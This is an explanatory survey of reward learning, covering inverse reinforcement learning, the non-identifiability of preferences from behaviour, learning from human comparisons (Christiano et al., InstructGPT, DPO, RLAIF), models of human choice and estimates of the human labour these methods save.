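Suppose the teacher takes route A nine times in ten. Costs of 0.54 per square of grass and 1.27 per square of bush fit those choices, but costs of 1 and 2.03 fit exactly as well, because both pairs make route B cost 2.2 more than A and the model's probabilities depend only on that difference. In another field, where the choice is between 22 squares of grass and 10 of bush, the grass has the lower total cost under the first pair (12.0 against 12.7), but the bush does under the second (20.3 against 22).

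Watching the teacher in the new field would show which pair is right, since the lower pair predicts grass on 68% of trips and the higher pair on only 16%. A field with 20 squares of grass or 12 of bush wouldn't help, because it only doubles both options in the old choice. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on proofs that demonstrations in as few as two environments can resolve the ambiguity if the environments differ enough. The paper's algorithm chooses where the teacher should demonstrate next, favouring environments that depend on the most uncertain parts of the reward. It learned rewards that transferred as well as those from other methods, with as few as a fifth of the demonstrations.

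### Separating aims from errors

These results assume that the teacher behaves well apart from some random noise. People also make systematic mistakes, such as underestimating how long things take. An algorithm that doesn't know the mistakes in advance has to infer from the same behaviour both what the person wants and how the person turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour is not enough to tell the two apart.

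They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, the process in the person that turns R into a policy. A pair is compatible with the person's behaviour π if p(R) = π. Any reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because p could produce π regardless of the reward. The driver who goes round the thicket could be any of the following.

| What the driver wants | How the driver plans | What a competent robot with that aim would do |
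|---|---|---|
| A short route with few bushes | Picks the best route | Go round thickets |
| Nothing | Makes the same moves whatever the aim | Anything |
| To make exactly these moves | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Copy the driver |
| A long route with many bushes | Picks the worst route for that aim | Seek out bushes |

More observation does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the algorithm knows what the person would do in every state, and all four explanations predict that behaviour perfectly. They add that if nothing is known about the planner, then for any policy a robot follows, there is a candidate reward under which the robot loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

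When many theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this preference helps here, measuring a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying p to R in any compatible pair produces the person's behaviour, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The empty explanations in the middle rows need only that program plus a line or two, so they are among the simplest possible. Reversing the sign of the reward in the first row and making the planner minimise instead of maximise gives the last row. These changes add only two minus signs, which have almost no effect on the program's length, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

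They also conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the empty ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, in one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is very short. Even if the conjecture is false, the sign reversal is enough to show that simplicity can't identify the true explanation.

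### Assuming that people are roughly rational

Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair". People regularly judge each other's aims and often agree, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. An algorithm needs such assumptions too. The maximum entropy formula assumes that people choose higher-reward routes more often. Reversing the sign of every reward would reverse the predicted behaviour, so the formula rules out the driver who wants bushes and plans badly.

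An algorithm can infer the wrong reward if it makes a wrong assumption about how the teacher chooses actions. Most algorithms assume that the teacher is optimal, follows a version of the maximum entropy model, or is "Boltzmann-rational", which means choosing each action with a probability that rises with the best return available after it. The last two models can assign different probabilities to the same behavior. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three routes are equally good, and two of them share their first turn. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann model gives one half to the route with its own first turn and one quarter to each of the others. If drivers actually choose whole routes, they take the separate route one third of the time, but an algorithm that assumes turn-by-turn choice predicts one half, so it infers that drivers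 dislike that route.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how wrong a model of the demonstrator can be before the inferred reward is seriously wrong. They call a model robust to a given kind of error if the inferred reward is always within a set distance of the true one. This distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. They don't use the numerical difference between rewards because two rewards can be numerically close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. They find that the standard models tolerate some errors, but that a slightly wrong discount factor, or a slightly wrong account of what actions lead to, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

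The robot's field gives a mild example. Suppose the driver's true cost for a bush is 2 and the driver discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9. The driver goes round the big thicket, which costs 8.1 rather than the 9.0 of going through, but pushes through the one-bush hedge, which costs 2 rather than the 6.1 of a nine-square detour. An algorithm that assumes no discounting infers from these two drives that a bush costs between 2.5 and 9, which excludes the true value. If it settles on 4, the robot will take a three-square detour round a single bush, at a cost of 3 rather than 4. The driver would have gone straight through, at a discounted cost of 2 rather than 2.7.

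Recording more drives would not correct the assumption about discounting. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes this kind of error from statistical error. It notes that when the model of the teacher is wrong, the algorithm still has a well-defined target reward, but that reward may differ from the teacher's.

Villin and colleagues' result is more reassuring. Their guarantees still hold if the teacher is slightly suboptimal, with an extra error proportional to the return the teacher loses. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, while Skalse and Abate allow a much wider range of rewards and consider the worst case. So a model of the teacher that leaves out small mistakes that lose little return may be good enough when the features are right. There is less reason for confidence when the model is wrong about how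 much the teacher values future rewards and the robot will work somewhere new.

### Modelling people's biases

Researchers can also build known biases into the model. People often discount hyperbolically, giving disproportionate weight to immediate rewards. Someone may plan to cook at home and then buy a burger when the shop is in front of them. Researchers who assume steady discounting would infer that this person simply prefers burgers, while those who assume hyperbolic discounting can infer that the person prefers to cook but gave in to temptation. Skalse and Abate cite work by Evans and colleagues (2016) that infers preferences with a hyperbolic model. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of the teacher led to large errors in the reward and better models reduced them.

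Researchers can only build in biases they know about, so others have tried to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies directly to a program that learns the planner and the reward together from behaviour alone. It does not apply if the program starts from a nearly rational planner and only adjusts it, or if the program is first trained on people's behaviour in tasks where their aims are known. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt of this kind promising, but Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019), who learned the planner and the reward in separate steps, found significant practical challenges.

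### Does the reward have to be the true one?

For many purposes, the learned reward doesn't have to match the teacher's. Abbeel and Ng's method guarantees performance close to the teacher's without recovering the teacher's reward. Skalse and Abate distinguish imitation, where a wrong reward is fine if it helps to reproduce the behaviour, from finding out what someone wants. A delivery robot that drives as well as its teacher is useful even if it has learned the wrong penalties for grass and bushes.

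This reply works best where the teacher is already good at the task and the environment stays much the same. It is weaker when the goal is to outperform people, move to new environments or have an aim that others can inspect, which Armstrong and Mindermann list among the main reasons to learn a reward. A reward of 1 for whatever the teacher did, as in the third row of their driver's table, reproduces the teacher's behavior perfectly, including every mistake.

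### Evidence beyond demonstrations

Knowing what bad behaviour looks like can also help identify the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses a baseline policy that is known or assumed to be much worse than the teachers, and selects the reward under which the teachers outperform the baseline by the most. A reward with its sign reversed would do badly because it would rank the baseline above the teachers.

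A robot can also ask about features the teacher may have overlooked while demonstrating, as in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). If a person carries a cup sometimes high and sometimes low, the height may not matter to them, or they may have been paying attention to something else. Most algorithms treat the variation as evidence that height matters little. In this system, the robot instead explains in words which features it is unsure about, and the person gives new demonstrations with those features in mind.

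Even careful demonstrations may show the wrong thing, because people don't always want a robot to act as they do. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, cite a finding that people want autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they themselves do. Their Stanford system therefore refines what it learns from demonstrations by asking people to compare the robot's own movements. In a study with a robot arm, 15 participants rated the system as more successful at learning what they wanted than a standard method that used demonstrations alone. Choosing between two movements is behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies in principle, and a person who always picked the worse movement would mislead the system. But the assumption that people can usually recognise the behaviour they want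 is weaker than the assumption that they can produce it with a joystick.

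## How is a reward learned from a teacher's judgements?

People who can't land a helicopter can usually tell a good landing from a bad one. They can also judge how a robot walks, even if it has too many joints for anyone to control at once. These teachers can't demonstrate the task, but an algorithm can fit a reward to their judgements.

### Approval and disapproval

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had people train simple programs with two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. Their method, TAMER, fits a function that predicts how much approval each action would get in each situation. The program takes the action with the highest predicted approval. If the trainer presses nothing, the function stays as it is, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

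A TAMER program looks only one action ahead, rather than adding up approval over time, because Knox and Stone assume that a trainer who approves of an action has already considered its consequences.

They tested the method on two tasks. In one, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and it chooses an action about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a person to judge each one. The method therefore spreads the credit for each key press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. In the other, nine people trained programs to play the puzzle game Tetris. By the third game, the programs cleared about 66 lines per game on average. A genetic algorithm by other researchers eventually cleared 586,103 lines per game, but it needed 3,000 games to do so and had learned nothing after 500. Most of the trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve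 their programs further.

So approval taught the programs quickly but not to the highest level. It also has two drawbacks. Someone has to watch the program while it learns, which is impractical if it needs thousands of hours of practice. Knox and Stone also suspect that trainers raise their standards as the program improves, so the same move earns less approval later.

### Choosing between two clips

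In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a reward model on people's judgements and used it to score all the behaviour that nobody had watched. They asked for comparisons rather than scores because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily. Each question showed two video clips, each one to two seconds long. The teacher picked the better clip, called it a tie, or said that the two were impossible to compare, in which case the researchers dropped the question.

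To learn from these answers, the algorithm needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo ratings used in chess. If the reward model predicts total rewards of R₁ and R₂ for the two clips, the probability that the teacher picks the first is

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

This is the maximum entropy formula for routes, with only two routes to choose from. For clips with predicted returns of 3 and 1, it gives 0.88. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the teacher's actual answer:

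| Teacher's answer | Probability under the model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| First clip | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Second clip | 0.12 | 2.13 |

A tie counts as half of each answer, which gives a loss of 1.13. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the total loss over all the answers. An answer's effect on the gap between the two returns is proportional to the probability of the answer the teacher did not give, so the unexpected answer has about seven times the effect of the expected one.

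As with the routes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the returns. Returns of 103 and 101 would give the same probabilities, so the comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward.

A single careless answer can change the network a great deal. If the predicted gap is 10 and the teacher presses the wrong key, the loss is 10. Christiano and colleagues limit this effect by assuming that the teacher answers at random one time in ten. No answer then has a probability below 0.05, so the loss cannot exceed about 3.

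### Asking while the program learns

The whole method is a loop, whose parts run at the same time:

1. The program acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The software cuts the recordings into clips and looks for informative pairs. It keeps several reward models, usually three, each fitted to a different random sample of the answers, and picks the pairs on which they disagree most.
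3. A person compares the clips in each pair.
4. The software refits the reward models to all the answers so far and averages their predictions to get the new reward.
5. The program trains on the new reward and begins to behave differently, which supplies new clips to ask about.

To measure how well this works, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that already had a reward. They hid the reward from the program during training and used it to score the result. They also built a simulated teacher that always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

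With 700 answers, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in all eight simulated robot tasks. People's answers were usually between half as useful and just as useful as the simulated teacher's. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, where people gave 5,500 answers per game.

| Game | Result compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close with 3,300 simulated answers |
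| Seaquest, Qbert | Close in the end with simulated answers, but slower; with human answers, the program never beat Qbert's first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Large improvement, but never equal with simulated answers |
| Enduro | Better with human answers |

In the robot tasks, a reward learned from 1,400 simulated answers gave slightly better results than the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because it gave positive values to any behaviour that usually came before high reward. The simulated teacher's answers came entirely from the true reward, so human insight can't explain the gain.

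Human insight probably did help in two other cases. In Enduro, a racing game, a program that moves at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom gets any reward to learn from. The human teachers favoured clips in which the car made any progress towards passing another. For a four-legged robot, the researchers asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. This worked better than the simulated answers, even though the true reward already included a handwritten bonus for staying upright. In both cases people supplied a shaping reward without writing a formula. But each result with human teachers comes from a single training run, so luck may have played a part. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward to compare with.

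They then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, using simulated answers. Asking all the questions at the start of training did the most damage. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the resulting reward model sometimes rewarded the program for avoiding lost points but not for winning them, so the program kept up very long rallies. A reward model fitted only to clips from early in training has no data on what the program does once it plays better, so the teacher has to keep answering as the program improves.

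Other parts of the method helped less consistently. In some tasks, picking pairs by disagreement did worse than picking them at random. Fitting the reward to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to exact scores in the robot tasks, where the size of rewards varies widely, but neither was consistently better in the Atari games.

### From clips to written answers

OpenAI used the same approach in 2022 to turn GPT-3, a language model that continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.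 The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. Finally, they trained the language model on that reward, using 31,000 prompts without human answers or rankings.

A whole answer counts as one action. For an answer y to a prompt x, the reward in the last step is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the language model now gives the answer, and π_ref is that probability before reinforcement learning began. The second term penalises answers that have become much more likely. It keeps the language model near the kind of text that the contractors ranked, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. A larger β keeps the model closer to that text. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter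 GPT-3.

Two contractors comparing the same pair of answers agreed 72.6% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model treats their disagreements as random noise around one shared reward, which may be wrong. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many judgements in such data are not real preferences, because people who have no opinion on a question often make one up when asked. In two data sets, they found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so it would not average out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

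### A reward inside the language model

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is complicated and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both steps. They start from a known result. For any reward r, the policy that does best under the penalised reward above is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

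where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Calculating Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer. But Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. The remaining expression depends only on the language model's probabilities, which the researchers can fit directly to people's comparisons.

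Suppose β is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of the answer people preferred and halved that of the other. The gap in implied reward is 0.5 × (ln 2 − ln ½) ≈ 0.69, so the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer is 0.67. Further training would widen the gap. The method still learns a reward from people, but the reward is implicit in how much training has changed the probabilities the language model gives to answers.

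Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 6 billion parameters. With the language model GPT-4 as the judge, its summaries of forum posts beat human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for standard reinforcement learning on a learned reward. People preferred its summaries to those from reinforcement learning 58% of the time. In its basic form, though, the method uses a fixed set of comparisons between the starting model's answers, so it lacks the new questions that kept the Pong program from going wrong. It relies on β to keep the language model from moving too far from the starting model.

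### Another model as the teacher

The teacher can be a language model instead of a person. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) gave a large language model a text and two responses, asked which response was better, and recorded the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2". The order of the responses affected the result, so they asked again with the order reversed and averaged the probabilities for each response. They then trained a reward model on these averages in the usual way.

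Human judges preferred summaries from the model trained on AI comparisons to those from a model that had only learned to imitate examples 71% of the time. For the model trained on human comparisons, the figure was 73%. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. The difference between AI and human comparisons was not statistically significant in either task. When the aim was to avoid harm, judges rated 88% of responses harmless after training on AI comparisons, 76% after training on human ones and 64% without either.

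Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. The judging model rated each response from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was its average rating, weighted by the probability it gave each number. This did at least as well as using a reward model trained on AI comparisons. A fixed judging model can rate everything the program produces, which a person can't, so ratings become practical again. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers later used such judges with written rubrics for tasks whose answers no fixed check can verify.

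With an AI teacher, the reward reflects what the judging model would choose, which only approximates what people would choose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) warns that bias or overconfidence in the judge can distort the aim of training. People's preferences affect the reward indirectly, through the judge's training and instructions.

### What a choice reveals

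Christiano and colleagues assume that people choose the clip with more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2023), call this the partial-return model and argue that it often misdescribes how people choose. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step on grass until it reaches the far side of the field. In each of two clips, it starts five squares from the far side and takes two steps, towards that side in one clip and away from it in the other.

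| | Towards the far side | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Best possible return from the start | −5 | −5 |
| Best possible return from the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The partial-return model gives each clip a 50% chance, though nearly anyone would pick the first. Knox and colleagues propose that people choose by regret, meaning how much a clip's decisions cost compared with the best ones available:

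$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big[\text{reward during the clip} + V(\text{end})\big]$$

V is the best return obtainable from a position. Putting the negative of regret into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred. The idea is similar to Knox and Stone's assumption that people already take the future into account when they approve or disapprove of a move.

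As with demonstrations, a wrong model of the teacher can lead to a wrong reward. But even when people choose by partial return, their choices can leave out essential information about the reward. Changing the robot's reward from −1 to +1 per step adds 4 points to both clips, so the predicted choices stay the same. But a robot trained on +1 per step would never finish crossing, because it would stop receiving reward once it finished. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing early endings from their tasks, although they did so because ending an episode when a robot falls over reveals that falling is bad.

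Chance creates a similar problem. A gamble with even odds of winning 11 or losing 10 is worth taking, but it isn't if the win is only 9. In both cases, a teacher who always picks the clip with more reward will rank winning above not gambling, and not gambling above losing, so the robot can't learn from these answers whether to gamble. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of choices made by regret would always identify a reward whose best policies are the right ones, and that choices made by partial return sometimes would not.

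They then tested both models on people. Participants learned to steer a delivery van around a grid, with the rewards explained as dollar amounts, and then compared short clips of the van's movements. Across 1,812 answers from 50 people, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the partial-return model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The models typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 57% and 54%, respectively, so neither predicted individual choices well. With several hundred answers or more, the rewards learned with either model led to nearly optimal driving. With fewer answers, the regret model succeeded more often.

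The regret model is also harder to use, because the algorithm has to estimate the best possible return under each candidate reward. It also assumes that teachers recognise the best decisions, which is less likely in tasks they know little about. The distinction may matter less for language models. Knox and colleagues note that the two models agree when both clips begin in the same situation, both run to the end and nothing happens by chance. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there.

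### Beyond comparisons

Comparisons may not be the most informative kind of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. The six were comparisons, ratings from 1 to 10, demonstrations, corrections of a flawed trajectory, scores for groups of similar situations and actions, and comparisons between such groups.

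In each environment, some other kind of feedback worked at least as well as comparisons. Judgements about groups generally gave the best results, though demonstrations were best for a swimming robot. When the researchers added errors, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward than those learned from scores for groups. However, a learned reward's similarity to the true reward did not reliably predict how well a robot performed. A simulated humanoid trained with a reward that matched the true one poorly walked nearly as well as an expert, while a four-legged robot trained with a closely matching reward did badly.

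All of this feedback came from software with access to the true reward, so the study can show how much information each kind of feedback carries, but not how well people can give it. To score a group of similar situations, for example, a person would need some way to see what the situations have in common.

### What the teacher believes

Every kind of feedback also depends on what the teacher thinks will happen next. Shaheen, West and Zhang tested this in a randomised experiment with 211 people, most of them students (*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, 2026). Participants helped plan routes for an elf who had to reach a cookie without falling into holes. Half read that the ground was stable, and the other half that it was slippery near the holes. The aim was the same for everyone, and nobody saw the elf move along a planned route.

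Participants guided an elf by choosing between two routes, dragging routes to correct them, and blocking routes with obstacles to force a new plan. Those who read that the ground was slippery steered the elf towards more cautious routes. The total shift was about one standard deviation, and participants' own ratings of the risk of slipping accounted for between a third and just over half of it. The researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections would not have removed the effect.

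An algorithm that assumes the teacher is right about the ground would mistake an unfounded fear of slipping for a preference for longer routes. Shaheen and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions were blunt and that real misunderstandings may be subtler. Participants also had no chance to discover their mistake, although a cautious teacher might never let a robot try the route that would reveal it.

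A teacher's judgements also depend on what the teacher believes the robot can do. A teacher might prefer a narrow path beside a drop if they think the robot never stumbles, but not if they think it often does. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) found that such beliefs significantly changed people's preferences. In the paper's simulations, it was often a mistake for teachers to assume that the robot would act perfectly after the clip ended. The paper also found that simple interventions could change people's beliefs, so researchers can tell teachers what a robot can do before asking them to judge it.

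## How much human labour does learning a reward save?

Few researchers have timed both ways of making a reward for the same task. The most complete record is for Crusher, an off-road vehicle. Its engineers first wrote its terrain costs by hand and later used demonstrations to train a system to produce them. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, compare the hours each method took. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives times for teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, people designed rewards by hand in two ways, so the results show how much labour a better tool can save without demonstrations or comparisons.

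| Task | Usual hand design | Alternative | Ratio of times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crusher: cost map from overhead images, for one test | 1–2 days | 1–2 hours drawing example paths | About 8 to 1 |
| Crusher: the same job in a timed trial | 60 minutes | 12 minutes drawing example paths | 5 to 1 |
| Crusher: costs from onboard sensors | Hundreds of hours | A few hours of driving | Perhaps 100 to 1 |
| Simulated backflip | 2 hours | Under an hour comparing clips | Over 2 to 1 |
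| Weights that work in several environments | All environments at once | Still by hand, but one environment at a time | About 2 to 1 |

The ratios vary so much partly because the tasks differ, and partly because the researchers did not all count the same kinds of work.

### Terrain costs for an off-road vehicle

Crusher used two cost functions. One turned satellite and aerial data into a cost map before each test, for planning the long route. The other turned readings from the vehicle's cameras and laser scanners into costs for the ground just ahead.

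To make the overhead map by hand, an engineer labelled some patches of the image by type of terrain, trained a classifier to label the rest, and chose a cost for each type. Preparing for a test this way took one to two days. LEARCH, which adjusts costs until the planner's routes resemble the teacher's, needed someone to draw example paths on the map for an hour or two. Silver and colleagues' figures leave out the work of turning the raw images into features, which people had to do for both methods.

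They also ran a timed trial on a 2 km² site. They scored the maps by how far the planned routes strayed from a separate set of example routes, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the maps used the example paths to set costs for the engineer's terrain types, instead of learning from the full set of image features.

| How the map was made | Human time | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain types, with costs chosen by hand | 40 + 20 = 60 minutes | 0.56 |
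| Terrain types, with costs learned from paths | 40 + 12 = 52 minutes | 0.52 |
| Full features, with costs learned from paths | 12 minutes | 0.43 |

Learning the costs saved only 8 minutes when someone still had to classify the terrain. Most of the saving came from skipping the classification. An engineer setting costs by hand needs the terrain types because raw features are hard to translate into costs. For example, Silver and colleagues ask whether a blue tint makes a patch of ground more or less dangerous.

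The loss measures resemblance to a person's routes, which is what LEARCH trains for, so it favours the learned maps. A fairer test compared the total costs that the onboard system recorded as Crusher drove the same course once with each map. Engineers had written the onboard cost function by hand, so it had no built-in bias towards learned maps. On two courses, Crusher drove slightly farther with the learned map, but its total cost was 23% and 15% lower.

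The onboard cost function took far more work. Over more than three years, engineers made 145 recorded changes to its structure and more than 300 to its parameters, and tried many others they never recorded. Silver and colleagues put the total at "easily hundreds of hours". To train its replacement, operators drove Crusher by remote control for a few hours, spread over several months. The final training set covered only about 3 km, but every metre showed which ground the operator chose and which nearby ground they avoided.

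The team then compared four cost functions over more than 150 km, with 295 short trips for each. A safety stop is an emergency halt to protect the vehicle.

| Cost function | Safety stops in 295 trips (approximate) | Average speed commanded |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 8 | 3.24 m/s |
| Learned with the long-range planner | 16 | 3.34 m/s |
| Learned with the short-range planner | 10 | 3.28 m/s |
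| The same, with adjusted examples | 9 | 3.39 m/s |

The version with twice as many stops had learned its costs with a planner that doesn't account for the vehicle's turning limits. That planner can dodge an obstacle at the last moment, so it reproduces the operator's routes even with fairly low obstacle costs. The real vehicle needed higher costs to start turning in time. Learning with the short-range planner, which accounts for the turning limits, largely solved this problem. For the last version, the researchers also replaced each example with a similar path that the planner could produce. This version drove faster than the hand-written one, reversed less often and put less load on the motors. The difference in safety stops was small enough to be due to chance.

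The learned function was about as safe as the hand-written one and slightly better in other ways. But the "few hours" exclude the time specialists spent working out which planner to use and how to adjust the examples, while the hundreds of hours for the hand-written function include designing, programming and testing each change. A ratio of 100 to 1 therefore overstates the saving for the first team to try the method, though a later team could reuse the solution.

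Learning also saves labour on upkeep. When engineers change the perception software, they may have to retune a hand-written cost function. The Crusher team had kept the raw sensor recordings, so it could run them through the new software and fit the costs again without more driving.

Reports on other driving projects are less detailed. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2012), in *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration*, again report better driving with less expert time than hand tuning. Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, learned a cost function for Baidu's self-driving cars. They explain that hand tuning is slow because engineers need thousands of driving scenarios to judge a single set of weights. They say their system reduces manual effort considerably but don't measure the reduction. They selected their training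 data from more than 1,000 hours of expert driving, about half a year's work for one full-time driver. Learning to drive on public roads seems to require far more demonstration than the few hours used for Crusher.

### A backflip

A person taught OpenAI's simulated robot to do a backflip by comparing about 900 pairs of short clips, which took less than an hour, or about four seconds per pair. Meanwhile, the program practised for about 70 simulated hours, and nobody had to watch most of them.

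The researchers spent two hours writing their own reward for the same trick. Their code amounts to this formula:

$$\text{reward} = \text{roll} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{effort} + 0.05\,\text{slide})$$

Roll is how fast the robot's body rotates backwards, and slide is how fast it moves backwards. Effort is the sum, over three joints, of the command to each joint times that joint's speed. Because roll multiplies everything else, a high jump earns no reward unless the robot is also rotating. The formula has no term for completing a flip or landing well. It is short enough to type in a minute, so most of the two hours presumably went into finding quantities and weights that worked.

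The robot learned to flip with this reward, but OpenAI calls the result "a lot less elegant" than the one from human feedback. The comparison covers a single trick, and the researchers who developed the learning method also wrote the hand-written reward and judged the results. Another engineer might have needed 30 minutes or a whole day to write it.

Who did the work may matter more than how many hours it took. Writing the reward formula required someone who understood the simulator's variables. For their main experiments, Christiano and colleagues hired contractors, gave them one or two sentences about each task, and needed 30 minutes to 5 hours of their time on each.

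### Better tools for writing by hand

An engineer who wants a reward to work in several environments usually tunes it on all of them together, and a change that fixes the behaviour in one can spoil it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan) instead had people design a separate reward for each environment, and an algorithm then inferred a common reward from those rewards.

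"Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer" compares designing a separate reward for each environment with designing one reward for all of them. The paper tested both approaches with 30 people in a grid world and 60 people who planned movements for a robot arm near a person and a vase. Participants set the weights with sliders and watched what the robot did. Designing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time on average. It also reduced regret, the return the robot loses by following the designed reward instead of the true one, by 69.8% in new environments.

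These savings may not carry over to an engineer's work. The participants were crowdworkers who could see the exact path the robot was supposed to take, so they only had to find weights that produced it. In further grid-world tests, the average reductions were smaller, at 25.7% for time and 43.6% for regret. With three, seven or nine environments instead of five, the difference in time was not significant.

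Still, the study shows that the saving from learning depends on how good the tools for hand design are. If a better tool had halved the 20 minutes that Crusher's engineer spent choosing costs, that step would have taken slightly less time than drawing the example paths, but classifying terrain would still have taken 40 minutes.

### Asking fewer questions

Learning a reward from comparisons saves little labour if the algorithm needs too many. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, report that an earlier method, PEBBLE, needed 25,000 comparisons to teach a simulated robot arm to open a drawer. A person spending four seconds on each would need about 28 hours. Their method generally performed as well with a twentieth as many comparisons, which would take less than an hour and a half.

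The method first trains the reward model on related tasks. Opening windows and doors has much in common with opening drawers, so a model trained on the first two needs only a few answers to adapt to the third. In the robot-arm experiments, this first stage used 10 tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million in all. Software answered these comparisons using existing reward functions for the tasks. The method therefore saves labour on a new task only if someone has already made rewards for the earlier ones or collected similar data another way.

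Hejna and Sadigh also tested the method with a person, who needed about 22 minutes to teach a simulated point to reach a target and about an hour to teach the arm to close a door. These times include waiting for the program to practise, and the person was an expert who knew the method and the tasks. The researchers also had to add a way to skip questions, because their algorithm chose pairs of clips on which its reward models disagreed, and the two clips often looked identical to people.

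Researchers have also tried to use fewer labels for language models. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, choose pairs of answers that differ moderately in predicted reward and together cover a wide range of text. *RLTHF* (2025) has a language model label all the data, then sends people only the cases it has probably mislabelled. At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, update the reward model and the language model as each new choice arrives. With fewer than 20,000 choices, they matched a standard method that used 200,000 choices collected in advance. Extrapolating from their results, they expect the advantage to grow to a thousandfold at a million choices.

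### What a label costs

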